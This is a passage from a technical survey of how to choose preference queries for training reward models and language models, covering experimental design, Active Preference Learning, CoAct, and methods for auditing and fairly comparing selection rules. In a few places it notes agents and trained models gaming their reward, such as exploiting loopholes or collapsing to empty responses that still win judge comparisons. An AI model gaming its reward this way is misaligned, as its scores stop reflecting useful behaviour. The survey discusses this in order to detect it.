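In *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026) avoid this by matching the trajectories in one pair to those in the other both ways round and using the smaller total distance. They study model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. They use comparisons between trajectories to learn the objective function that scores these plans.

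They found that choosing pairs by uncertainty and distance from already labelled pairs generally worked poorly. This measure ignores the distance between the two trajectories in the new pair, so it can favour a pair of nearly identical ones. The version that worked most consistently scores a pair as

$$U \times (D + d),$$

where $U$ is the uncertainty, $D$ is the distance to the nearest labelled pair and $d$ is the distance between the two trajectories.

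For example, a pair of identical trajectories might have $U = 0.5$, $D = 10$ and $d = 0$, while a more useful pair has $U = 0.4$, $D = 6$ and $d = 8$. Under $U \times D$, the identical pair scores 5 and the more useful pair scores 2.4. Under $U \times (D + d)$, the identical pair still scores 5, but the more useful pair scores 5.6.

El Hasnaouy and colleagues tested this on a simulated system of three masses connected by springs, where a program labeled whichever trajectory settled sooner as preferred. After 20 initial labels and 20 selected ones, the controller settled in 8.5 steps on average, compared with 8.9 for a controller trained on all 300 available labels. It also beat a controller trained on 40 randomly selected labels. However, in each round the researchers fitted the controller twice and kept the version with the shorter worst-case settling time. In a real project, a person would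 have to make that comparison.

The program selected one query at a time, so the experiment tests distance from earlier labels, not variety within a batch. Selecting the ten highest-scoring queries at once could still produce ten that are nearly identical, since none of them has a label yet. To prevent this, the program could treat each selected query as labelled before scoring the remaining ones, as greedy k-centre selection does.

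### Covering the directions in which the reward is uncertain

Experimental design replaces general variety with a more specific aim, which is to choose pairs whose feature differences reveal each part of the reward. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features and the two clips in query $i$ differ by the vector $x_i$. The program keeps a table called the information matrix,

$$V = \lambda I + \sum_i x_i x_i^\top,$$

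where $\lambda I$ is a small starting amount in every direction. The uncertainty about a candidate pair with difference $x$ is $x^\top V^{-1} x$. It is high if earlier queries contained little information about that kind of difference.

For a robot with two features, speed and steadiness, suppose nine queries compare clips that differ by 1 in speed and are equally steady. With $\lambda = 1$, the matrix is

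$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Another query about speed, with $x = (1, 0)$, scores 0.1. A query about steadiness, with $x = (0, 1)$, scores 1, so the program selects it. The program can update the matrix without waiting for the person's answer, because the formula uses only the clips' features. The lower-right entry rises to 2, and the score for a copy of the steadiness query falls to 0.5. The program can fill a batch this way without a separate diversity filter.

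Suppose instead that faster clips are always steadier, so all nine queries have a difference of (1, 1). Another query like these scores only 0.11. A query that trades speed against steadiness, with a difference of (1, −1), still scores 2, as it did before the first label. More labels on (1, 1) queries would never reduce that uncertainty. Good coverage here means having queries in every direction that could affect the choice of policy.

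Two standard approaches are D-optimal design, which maximises the determinant of the matrix, and G-optimal design, which minimises the largest uncertainty among the candidates. In the nine-query speed example, the determinant is 10. Another speed query would raise it to 11, while a steadiness query would raise it to 20.

This matrix treats all answers as equally reliable. It leaves out the Fisher information's factor $p(1-p)$, which is close to zero when the answer is obvious. Doubling the difference between two clips always quadruples the score, even if everyone would then give the same answer.

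### What the guarantees assume and deliver

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat the entire budget as one batch. Their program first explores the environment to learn how it responds to actions. It then repeatedly finds the two policies whose expected features differ most in directions that the matrix covers poorly, and adds that difference to the matrix. Finally, it runs all the selected policies and sends the pairs of trajectories to people. People don't have to wait for the program between answers, and researchers can reuse the trajectories to learn a different reward from new labels.

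The guarantee assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, that people's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the program can learn the environment accurately. With high probability, the trained policy's return is then within $\varepsilon$ of the best available policy's. The number of comparisons needed grows as

$$\frac{\kappa^2 d^2}{\varepsilon^2},$$

leaving out factors such as the length of the task. It doesn't depend on the number of states or actions, but halving the permitted error takes four times as many labels.

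The quantity $\kappa$ is the largest possible value of $1/(p(1-p))$, so it measures how uninformative an obvious comparison can be. If the returns of two trajectories can differ by at most 2, $\kappa$ is about 9.5. Raising that limit from 2 to 5 increases $\kappa$ to about 150 and the bound on the number of labels by a factor of about 250. Zhan and colleagues show that comparing single actions can avoid much of this growth, but people would then have to judge each action by its long-term consequences.

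Finding the two most informative policies may also be impractical. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the search is computationally intractable even in environments with finitely many states and actions. They instead draw a reward at random from a bell curve that is wider in directions where the matrix contains less information, train a policy on that reward, and compare one of that policy's trajectories with one from the previous policy.

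They make the same assumptions about the reward and people's answers, and also assume that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward it receives. Under these assumptions, the total shortfall in return over $T$ rounds grows no faster than $\sqrt{\kappa d^3 T}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound on the average shortfall per round therefore roughly halves when the number of rounds quadruples.

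That bound applies to a version that makes a query in every round. Another version collects a batch of trajectory pairs and uses experimental design to choose which pairs people compare, so several people can answer at once. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues report that the batch version performed about as well with far fewer queries, and that their approach was competitive with training on the true reward.

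Both methods reduce uncertainty about the reward even where people's preferences are already clear. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues that this wastes labels. Suppose the estimated gap in return is 3 ± 2 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.5 for another. G-optimal design would focus on the first pair because its range is wider, even though the whole range is above zero and so the preference is clear. The paper's greedy rule subtracts the size of the estimated gap from the margin of error and picks the pair with the larger result. The results here are −1 and 0.3, so it chooses the second pair, which is nearly tied.

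The greedy rule can need far fewer labels than a G-optimal method. Suppose one of $d$ unrelated comparisons has a gap of only $\epsilon$ and the others have a gap of 1. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, a G-optimal method needs $d/\epsilon^2$ labels and the greedy rule needs $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 comparisons and $\epsilon = 0.1$, these expressions equal 10,000 and 200.

The paper's main guarantee is for a more elaborate algorithm and assumes a fixed pool of pairs, known features, a correct model of people's answers and no exact ties. With high probability, the final reward model correctly predicts the preferred item in every pair. The paper also proves a lower bound on the number of labels that any reliable method needs. Apart from logarithmic factors, the main term in the algorithm's label count is within a factor of about 1.2 of this bound if the true gaps are at most 2, and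 about 19 if they are at most 5.

This guarantee has two practical drawbacks. The algorithm must collect a second set of answers to all the queries from its main rounds before the final fit, because the proof requires that earlier answers not influence which queries the fit uses. The algorithm is also designed to rank every pair correctly, so it may use most of its queries on near-ties that hardly affect the agent.

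The paper tested the simpler greedy rule on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences between chatbot responses, using a batch size of 50 and 50 runs. Training on the comparisons it chose gave more accurate predictions of preferences than training on those chosen by five alternatives. D-optimal design did well at first but then improved slowly, probably because it did not use people's answers in this test. Uncertainty sampling started slowly but eventually came close to the greedy rule. A project that uses experimental design could therefore rely on the information matrix for its first batches and give more weight to near-ties later, as long as people can still judge them.

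## Choosing pairs of language-model responses

When the trajectories are responses to prompts, the program has to choose which prompts to use and which two responses to each prompt to compare. With 1,000 prompts and eight responses to each, there are 28,000 possible pairs. If responses to different prompts could also be paired, there would be almost 32 million.

Candidates are also easier to produce than in robotics, because a language model can write many responses in the time a person takes to compare two. A pretrained model's responses are varied and mostly sensible from the start, so people don't begin by comparing failures, such as two clips of a robot falling over.

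A common recipe picks prompts at random and responses by score. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes generating four responses to each prompt and having a judge model score them, usually from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. The highest-scoring response becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. For helpfulness data, a pair is kept only if the best score is above 6 and the gap is at least 2. This recipe saves no labels, because the judge scores all four responses before two are picked, whereas an active method picks the pair first and asks for one comparison.

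### The two stages of Active Preference Learning

The best-known active method comes from Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. They train with direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model, so they calculate a reward from the language model itself:

$$\hat r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

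where $\pi$ is the current model, $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is a constant, here 0.2. If training has made one response 100 times as likely and another 100 times less likely, their rewards are 0.92 and −0.92, and the margin between them is 1.84.

On a task of summarising Reddit posts, the full method works like this:

1. Draw 8,192 prompts at random and sample eight responses to each. Estimate the model's entropy for a prompt as the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over its eight responses.
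2. Keep the 2,048 prompts with the highest entropy and generate a pair of responses to each.
3. Request labels for the 128 pairs with the largest margins.
4. Reset the model to its starting weights, train it on all the labels so far and repeat.

The model therefore writes about 70,000 responses to select 128 pairs. The entropy here measures how varied the model's responses are, whereas in robotics it measures uncertainty about which clip a person will prefer. Selecting by entropy also tends to favour prompts with long answers, because the entropy adds up the uncertainty of every word. A 100-word response with a probability of 0.8 per word contributes 22.3, while a 20-word response with a probability of 0.5 per word contributes 13.9.

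The second stage reverses uncertainty sampling by requesting labels where the model is most confident. Muldrew and colleagues want to find pairs that the model ranks confidently but wrongly. Direct preference optimisation weights each pair by the probability that the model gives to the wrong ranking. For a margin of 3, the weight is 0.95 if the judge disagrees with the model and 0.05 if the judge agrees. For a tie, it is 0.5 either way. Large-margin pairs therefore have a higher average weight than ties only if the model is wrong about more than half of them. The reset in step 4 also weakens the argument, because it returns every margin to 0, so all pairs have the same weight at first.

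GPT-4 supplied all the labels and also judged the trained models. When asked twice about 50 pairs, it gave the same answer over 90% of the time, compared with about 60% for GPT-3.5. The table shows win rates in percent, averaged over nine runs, for two language models with about 800 million parameters each. The win rates are against the starting model on film reviews and against human-written summaries on Reddit posts.

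| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy | Margin | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256 | 76 | 74 | 82 | 81 |
| Film reviews | 768 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 92 |
| Summaries | 256 | 55 | 57 | 56 | 55 |
| Summaries | 512 | 56 | 58 | 60 | 59 |

With only 128 labels, the methods were nearly equal. We would expect this because every margin is 0 before the first training round, so the first batch is arbitrary. On film reviews, the advantage of choosing by margin shrank from six points at 256 labels to two at 768. Muldrew and colleagues recommend using the margin alone because the entropy stage adds computation without a consistent benefit.

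### Opposite rules with the same name

Two papers from 2026 test Active Preference Learning but implement its second stage in opposite ways. *Random Is Hard to Beat* selects the pairs with the largest margins, as in the original. In *COACT*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) use the method as a baseline, but their version selects the pairs with the smallest margins.

| Study | Prompts selected | Pairs selected | Source of labels |
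|---|---|---|---|
| Muldrew and colleagues | Highest entropy | Largest margin | GPT-4 |
| *Random Is Hard to Beat* | Highest entropy | Largest margin | Reward models and GPT-5 models |
| Xu and colleagues (baseline) | Highest entropy | Smallest margin | GPT-5, given the correct answers |

Given one pair with a margin of 0.1 and another with a margin of 3, the first two studies would label the pair with the larger margin, and the third would label the one with the smaller margin. Results from favoring large margins are therefore little evidence about favoring small ones, and vice versa. Neither 2026 paper compared the two approaches.

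### A large test against random selection

*Random Is Hard to Beat* trained four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. Each model first imitated the preferred responses in a dataset, then learned from comparisons between its own new responses. Harmlessness and helpfulness prompts came from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, and general instructions came from UltraFeedback, with 10,000 examples per task. Each run had 625 training steps of 64 pairs, equivalent to using 10,000 labelled pairs four times each.

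All the labels came from models. The judges were a weak reward model built on DeBERTa, a stronger one called Skywork, a safety-focused one called Beaver, and three sizes of GPT-5. The researchers measured how often the judge preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's. They also measured the change in average accuracy on seven general benchmarks, to check whether the model had lost other abilities.

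The experiments covered 27 combinations of task, judge and language model, with three runs for each selection rule. For each task, the table averages the results over the combinations of judge and language model. Accuracy changes are in percentage points.

| Task | Combinations | Random: win rate | Active: win rate | Random: accuracy change | Active: accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 12 | 75% | 78% | −3.1 | −0.2 |
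| Helpfulness | 6 | 84% | 78% | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Instruction following | 9 | 60% | 54% | −2.9 | −2.9 |

Active selection had the higher win rate in only 10 of the 27 combinations. With the full GPT-5 as judge, the model trained on randomly selected pairs beat the starting model in 54.7% of comparisons. The model trained on actively selected pairs did so in 49.0%, so it was no better than the starting model.

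A high win rate didn't always mean a better model. When Gemma-2B trained with Beaver as judge, its average response length fell from 206 characters to zero, while its win rate rose above 70%. When asked what naphthalene does, one model trained with DeBERTa responded with a claim about an election.

Average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six combinations with random selection and in three with active selection. The paper suggests that active selection may make training more stable when such collapses are likely. This evidence is weak because one collapsed run out of three is enough to cause a drop that large. On instruction following with Skywork as judge, two of the three language models had large drops with both random and active selection.

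The paper's explanation is that pretrained models already have most of the knowledge they need, so preference training mainly changes their style. Their own responses are then informative enough that a random sample provides plenty of variety with almost no extra computation. The experiments don't test this directly, as a comparison of pools with more and less variety would.

The size of the label budget could be another reason. Most of the advantage Muldrew and colleagues found on film reviews had disappeared by 768 labels, so an experiment with 10,000 could miss an early advantage. The paper also tested no model above 7 billion parameters and only one active selection rule, which had no diversity step.

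### CoAct and the value of self-labelled pairs

Xu and colleagues report better results for active selection on mathematics and physics problems. Their system, CoAct, samples eight solutions to each problem. It marks a solution with the most common final answer as preferred and one with the least common final answer as rejected. If six of the eight solutions have the same final answer, the preferred solution has a consistency of 6/8.

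In each round, CoAct sends 300 pairs to GPT-5, which checks them against the correct answers. Half are the pairs with the lowest consistency. The other half have high consistency but come from problems unlike those GPT-5 has already confirmed, to catch wrong answers that the model repeats. CoAct trains on the remaining high-consistency pairs using its own labels. It also writes new problems similar to the confirmed ones and labels those itself.

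The table gives accuracy in percent after four rounds, which used 1,200 GPT-5 labels.

| Model | Task | Random | Entropy, then smallest margin | CoAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | School mathematics | 34.6 | 39.4 | 43.6 |
| Llama3-8B | Competition mathematics | 12.1 | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Llama3-8B | Physics | 9.6 | 14.9 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | School mathematics | 93.6 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Competition mathematics | 70.9 | 70.2 | 75.7 |
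| Qwen3-4B | Physics | 44.1 | 52.5 | 54.0 |

CoAct did best in every row, but mostly because it had more training data. It trained on 865 to 1,792 pairs per round, while the other methods trained on 300. Without the self-labelled pairs and new problems, it scored 36.4, 11.9 and 13.5 on the three Llama tasks. Its selection rule alone did worse than the smallest-margin baseline on all three tasks and no better than random selection on competition mathematics.

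Xu and colleagues also calculate that if a share $\epsilon$ of self-labels is wrong at random, $N$ self-labels contain at most as much information as $N(1-2\epsilon)^2$ correct ones. In Llama's first round on school mathematics, CoAct added 565 self-labeled pairs, and GPT-5 agreed with about 80% of the labels. If the other 20% were random errors, the 565 labels would contain at most as much information as about 203 correct ones. But the errors aren't random, since a model can make the same mistake in most of its solutions. By the fourth round, more than 80% of the high-consistency pairs that CoAct flagged as suspicious had wrong labels.

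The smallest-margin baseline gives better evidence about selection, because it used the same number of labels as random selection. It did better than random selection in five of the six rows. The physics results are noisy, since the test has only 156 problems, so each is worth 0.64 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that selection matters more when the model has more room to improve. This fits Qwen's results, where the gain was one point on school mathematics and eight on physics.

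These tasks have correct answers, unlike most of the tasks in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. A small margin here may mean that the model hasn't learned to solve the problem, while on open-ended requests it may only mean that the two responses are equally good. CoAct also depends on comparing final answers, so it would need another measure of agreement for essays or advice.

### Asking only above a threshold

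Most selection rules rank the candidates and select a fixed number for labeling. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) instead proposes evaluating each pair as it arrives and requesting a label only if the model's uncertainty about it exceeds a threshold. The number of queries then depends on how quickly that uncertainty falls.

The theoretical version assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. It measures uncertainty as $\sqrt{x^\top V^{-1} x}$, where $V$ is the information matrix from experimental design. In the earlier robot example, after nine queries about speed, the uncertainty is 0.32 for another speed query and 1 for a steadiness query. With a threshold of 0.5, the program skips the speed query and asks about steadiness. After three steadiness answers, the uncertainty of a steadiness query falls to 0.5 and the program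 stops asking.

Ji and colleagues prove that the number of queries has an upper bound proportional to $d^2/\Delta^2$, up to logarithmic factors, however many prompts arrive. Here $d$ is the number of features and $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in reward between a best response and a worse one. To set the threshold, the designer has to know this gap or try several values.

The practical version uses the margin from direct preference optimisation. If the margin is below 1.5, meaning the model gives its favoured response less than an 82% chance of being preferred, the program requests a label. Otherwise, it trains on the model's own prediction. The formula in the paper has the inequality the wrong way round, but the intended rule is clear from the text and results. Raising the threshold from 1.0 to 1.8 increased the number of queries from 16,000 to 43,000.

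Ji and colleagues tested the rule on a 7-billion-parameter model and a dataset of 62,000 labelled pairs. The score is an average over six general benchmarks.

| Training | Labels used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 57.29 |
| Standard training, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| Standard training, full dataset | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| Threshold rule without pseudo-labels | 43,000 | 58.50 |
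| Threshold rule with pseudo-labels | 32,000 | 59.01 |

The threshold rule used about half the labels and still did better than standard training. But standard training did almost as well when stopped early, so most of the saving in labels didn't require a selection rule. Without pseudo-labels, the threshold rule did no better than stopping early, which suggests that its advantage came from training on the model's own predictions. Its higher overall score was also entirely due to one benchmark, which tests common misconceptions. On the other five, the threshold rule averaged 61.7 and standard training 62.0.

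A low threshold of 1.0 reduced the score on school mathematics problems to 20.4, from 27.9 before any preference training. Projects that use pseudo-labels should check a sample of them for each kind of task.

### Responses at set points in the score distribution

The language-model counterpart of stratified sampling is to score many responses to a prompt and pick two from set points in the score distribution, as Xiao and colleagues did. Their best combination paired a response two standard deviations above the mean with one two standard deviations below it. These are roughly the 98th and 2nd percentiles if scores follow a bell curve.

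They started from a problem with the usual practice of pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. When they increased the number of responses per prompt from 5 to 200, the trained models mostly stopped improving or got worse. If scores follow a bell curve, the lowest of five is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, while the lowest of 200 is 2.7 below. A response that bad may be so easy to reject that the model learns little from it.

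Xiao and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the preferred response from the whole sample and the rejected one as the lowest-scoring of five random responses. With this rule, generating more responses improved the trained model, up to a point. They use the lowest of five to approximate a response two standard deviations below the mean, but by the bell-curve calculation it is usually much closer to the mean. The exact position may therefore matter less than avoiding the very worst response.

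These results don't show that fewer human labels are needed. A reward model scored every response, and its ranking became the label, so nobody checked which response was better. If the reward model scores long responses too highly, for example, the selected pairs will train the language model to write longer ones. When stratified sampling is used to choose pairs for people to label, the scores only determine which pairs they see, and a person can still reverse the predicted order.

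For a given gap in scores, a pair's value also depends on how good its responses are. *AIR* (2025) found that a pair scoring 9 and 7 is more useful than one scoring 3 and 1. With similar gaps, pairs whose preferred response scored at least 8 produced models that averaged 9.35 points higher than pairs whose preferred response scored 6 or less. This agrees with a proof in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) that a step of direct preference optimisation doesn't raise the probability of a good response that is missing from the data. In practice, training on similar responses can still raise that probability, because a language model uses the same weights for all of them.

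In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) look for pairs of responses with a large gap in reward before collecting labels. They generate responses with 30 language models and use an ensemble to estimate each response's reward and the uncertainty of that estimate. One of their rules picks the pair with the largest plausible gap. Suppose the estimates for three responses are 5 ± 1, 4 ± 3 and 1 ± 1. The second could be worth 7 and the third 0, so the rule picks those two. Another rule draws two sets of plausible rewards at random and pairs the best response under one set with the worst under the other.

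These two rules produced better training data than random pairs and several other active rules, and matched or beat earlier methods with as little as one sixth of the data. The candidate responses came from models of very different ability, so there was more to gain from choosing well than when one model writes them all. This may be why the result differs from that of *Random Is Hard to Beat*. A large language model again supplied the labels.

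### How few of the labels came from people

None of these experiments asked people to judge the pairs that an active rule had just selected. Ji and colleagues call their labels human, but their dataset appears to be the one used to train the chatbot Zephyr. Melikidze and colleagues describe that kind of data as synthetic, with a judge model choosing the preferred response. *ActiveDPO* (2025) starts with human preferences but uses them to train a reward model, which then labels each new response.

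The closest test is the one on near-ties in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. It used recorded human choices but didn't measure whether training a language model on them would improve its responses.

With human labels, the extra time that active selection takes would also matter less. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, a cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection. That difference is large when a model supplies the labels. But people spending a minute on each of 64 pairs would take over an hour, so another three minutes would hardly matter if active selection made the labels more useful.

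## Checking coverage and comparing strategies fairly

Researchers can check a batch of queries without training an agent. Before people see the batch, they can count the behaviours in the clips, and afterwards they can count how many queries produced usable answers.

### Five checks on a batch

| Check | What to count | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Return strata | Share of clips from each stratum of predicted return | Errors in the predicted returns, and different behaviour with the same return |
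| Distinct trajectories | Number of trajectories that supply the clips | Different trajectories that show the same behaviour |
| Distance to labels | Distance from each pool item to the nearest labelled clip | Behaviour outside the pool, and differences that the distance measure ignores |
| Current policy | Share of clips from the agent's latest trajectories | Behaviour that a better policy would need |
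| Ties and skips | Share of queries with each answer | Guesses about clips that look alike |

The first check depends on the accuracy of the reward model. If the model overrates clips that exploit a loophole, the top stratum will seem well covered even if it contains nothing good, so someone should watch a few clips from each stratum. The check also ignores how clips are paired. With 14 clips from each of three strata, random pairing gives about 14 pairs that compare different strata, while pairing within strata gives none. The project should therefore count pairs as well as clips.

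A simple count of trajectories hides repetition. The effective number of trajectories corrects for this:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2},$$

where $s_i$ is the share of clips that come from trajectory $i$. If 42 clips come from 42 trajectories, the effective number is 42. If three trajectories supply seven clips each and 21 others supply one each, there are 24 distinct trajectories but the effective number is only 10.5.

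In the distance check, an average over the whole pool can hide a gap. If 95 trajectories are at an average distance of 1 from a labelled clip and five good ones are at a distance of 8, the overall average is 1.35, which looks fine. A separate average for each stratum would reveal the gap. The largest distance would too, but a single broken rollout can also make it large.

The share of clips that come from the current policy goes out of date as the agent trains, so the project team should recompute it before each feedback session. Even when the share is high, the clips may lack variety.

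Skipped queries change what the labels cover. A batch of 21 pairs drawn uniformly from the earlier pool of 80 poor, 15 middling and 5 good trajectories contains about 13 pairs in which both trajectories are poor. If people skip half of those, only about 14 labels remain. The project should repeat the other four checks on the answered queries alone.

### An audit of three batches

The table shows the results of two of these checks on that pool, with 21 pairs (42 clips) per batch. The numbers are averages over many batches, and a trajectory can appear more than once. The confidence column shows an invented case in which every pair contains one of three unusual trajectories that the reward models disagree about. One of the three is poor, one is middling and one is good, and each appears in seven pairs. The other clip in each pair is drawn at random from the remaining 97 trajectories.

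| | Uniform | Equal strata | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor clips | 33.6 | 14 | 24.1 |
| Middling clips | 6.3 | 14 | 10.0 |
| Good clips | 2.1 | 14 | 7.9 |
| Distinct trajectories | 34 | 27 | 22 |
| Effective number | 30 | 19 | 10 |

Uniform sampling gives the most varied batches but the least balanced ones. They contain only two good clips on average, and 12% of them contain none.

Equal strata correct the balance, but the 14 good clips must come from five trajectories, so each good trajectory appears 2.8 times on average. The extra clips are useful if they show different parts of those trajectories. If all five trajectories show the same gait, people see that gait 14 times.

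The confidence batch is better balanced across returns than the uniform batch, but three trajectories fill half of it. Checking only the return strata wouldn't reveal this, because even a perfectly balanced batch can have the same problem. If the program drew seven of the 21 partners from each return group, the batch would have 14 poor, 14 middling and 14 good clips, but the same three trajectories would still supply half of them.

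Comparing each of the three unusual trajectories seven times may still be a good use of the budget if, for example, they all show a loophole that the agent has started to exploit.

### Measuring accuracy on a separate sample

A reward model's accuracy is the share of comparisons in which it predicts the person's answer. Comparisons chosen by a selection rule make a poor test set, even if they are held out of training, because they over-represent the kinds of comparisons the rule selects.

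Suppose 80% of the candidate pairs have a narrow gap in return, 15% have a medium gap and 5% have a wide one. The reward model gets 60%, 80% and 90% of them right. A test set with equal numbers of each kind suggests an accuracy of 76.7%. The accuracy over the whole pool is

$$0.80 \times 60\% + 0.15 \times 80\% + 0.05 \times 90\% = 64.5\%.$$

Reweighting can correct the first figure. Each test pair gets a weight equal to its group's share of the pool divided by that group's share of the test set. The weights are 2.4 for narrow gaps, 0.45 for medium gaps and 0.15 for wide ones. With 100 test pairs of each kind, the weighted number of correct answers is 144 + 36 + 13.5 = 193.5 out of 300, or 64.5%.

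Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. With 300 pairs, the standard error is about 4.0 percentage points for the reweighted test and 2.8 for a uniform one, so the reweighted test needs about twice as many labels to be equally precise. Reweighting also fails if some pairs had no chance of being selected. A rule that always selects the most uncertain pairs never collects labels for the least uncertain ones, and reweighting can't replace those missing labels. Testing on a separate uniform sample avoids both problems.

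Pool-wide accuracy can hide the errors that harm the policy most. In this example, raising accuracy on wide gaps from 90% to 100% would add only 0.5 points to the total, while raising it on narrow gaps from 60% to 65% would add 4 points. But mistaking a terrible clip for a good one could ruin the policy, while mistakes about near-ties usually do little harm. The project should therefore report accuracy for each kind of pair as well as the total. Human error also limits the score. If people pick the better clip in 60% of narrow-gap pairs, a perfect reward model would match only 60% of their answers on those pairs.

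To compare two selection rules, the project should test the reward models they produce on the same pairs, because only the pairs on which the models disagree can show which is more accurate. Suppose the models disagree on 40 of 300 test pairs, and the first is right on 26 of those and the second on 14. The first model is four percentage points more accurate, but two equally accurate models would split at least this unevenly about 8% of the time.

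### What to hold constant

In a fair comparison, every selection rule draws from the same pool and is used with the same reward model, reinforcement learning algorithm, and feedback schedule. Many published studies compare whole systems instead. In the main online experiments of Kharyal and colleagues, for example, the new method differed from its four competitors in both its feedback schedule and its sampling rule. The results show which system did best, but not how much of the difference came from query selection.

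Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, took more care with one such difference, the amount of data each method had. Their method gives the lowest possible reward to 50,000 steps of mostly random behaviour and trains the reward model on them before anyone answers a query. They gave the competing methods the same 50,000 steps, because otherwise the new method might have won only by having more data.

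Keeping the pool of trajectories the same is harder when the agent learns online, because after the first batch, different labels lead to different reward models, agents and trajectories. The project can run two tests. In the first, every rule selects from one frozen pool, so only the selection differs. In the second, each rule runs through the whole of training, which shows whether any advantage lasts once the rule affects the pool.

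Human effort should also be equal. The number of labels measures it only roughly, because a comparison shows two clips and a rating shows one. Kharyal and colleagues gave every method the same number of judgements, so people would have had to assess twice as many clips for the comparison methods. Their rating method did well despite using fewer clips. If a comparison method had won, the extra clips could have been the reason.

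Time is a better measure of human effort than the number of clips. In a study with 20 participants, *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) counted how many judgements people could make in 30 minutes. For the running cheetah, a comparison took at least twice as long as a rating, mainly because the two clips were often very similar. Selection rules can therefore differ in how many answers they collect per hour. If ordinary pairs take four seconds and near-identical pairs take eight, a rule that picks ordinary pairs collects 900 answers in an hour, while one that picks near-identical pairs collects 450. A learning curve plotted against labels would not show this difference, so the project should also plot results against minutes of human time.

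People spend time on more than watching clips. In a user study by Muslimani and Taylor, the larger budget was 48 comparisons for each of two methods. The clips lasted about two seconds, so watching each one once took just over six minutes, but the sessions took 60 to 90 minutes, including instructions and practice. A comparison of strategies should also report computing time, separately from labelling time.

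### Runs, baselines and outcomes

Results from preference-based training vary a lot between runs. Suppose two selection rules each produce returns with a standard deviation of 150, similar to PEBBLE's on the two walker tasks. Their average returns must then differ by more than about 220 to be statistically significant at the 5% level with five runs per rule, or about 140 with ten. Each run should repeat the query selection as well as the agent's training, because otherwise one rule could score higher just from a lucky set of labels.

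Testing several rules raises the chance of a false positive. If no rule is really better, four independent comparisons at the 5% level still have an 18.5% chance of producing at least one significant result. Kharyal and colleagues compared their method with four others on each task, so they corrected for this by dividing the threshold by four, to 1.25%.

Every comparison should include uniform sampling. Yuan and colleagues call it the most common baseline and note that it can compete with active selection in many environments. If a study compares two selection rules only with each other, the winner might still be worse than uniform sampling. Experiments on fixed datasets also need a baseline agent trained with zero reward.

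The final measure should be the trained agent's true performance, along with the reward model's accuracy. A more accurate reward model may not produce a better agent, as Zhou and Biyik found. Performance should be reported with at least two numbers, because one rule may help the agent learn quickly while another produces a better agent in the end. Muslimani and Taylor report both the final return and the area under the learning curve, which adds up the return over all of training.

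If a task has no reward function to measure true performance, people can judge videos of the finished agents without knowing which rule trained each one. These judges should be different from the people who supplied the training labels. Otherwise, an agent could be judged successful for matching one labeller's unusual taste.

### Simulated teachers and people

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk and run. Some agents learned from a simulated teacher and others from a crowd of 2,033 people. In both cases, the researchers chose queries by ensemble disagreement. Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority answer became the label. Feedback came in ten rounds, the last at step 190,000. The table gives returns as a fraction of the return with the true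 reward, averaged over ten runs.

| Training steps | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 190,000 | People | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Up to 190,000 | Simulated | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| 190,000 to 500,000 | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 190,000 to 500,000 | Simulated | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The two kinds of label gave almost the same results until feedback ended, and then the agents trained by people fell behind. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people struggled to guide the agent once the clips resembled the target behaviour. But people agreed with each other more in the later rounds, so the clips may not have become harder to judge. People may have been agreeing on something that the official reward doesn't measure. The agent that people taught to walk ended up running, with both feet leaving the ground.

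In the first round, when people and the simulated teacher judged the same pairs, people did better. After 20,000 more steps, the walking agent reached 0.87 with people's labels and 0.69 with simulated ones. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this difference to ties. People often declared them, but the simulated teacher never did, because it would have called two clips equal only if their returns were identical.

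Metcalf and colleagues asked for 200 labels to be sure of 100 usable ones. In the worst round, the majority answer was "cannot tell" for 27 of the 200 pairs. A fair comparison should count the time people spend on queries they can't answer, since one selection rule may produce far more of them than another. However, Lee and colleagues found that, on the four-legged robot, agents learned better from a simulated teacher that skipped some queries than from one that answered them all.

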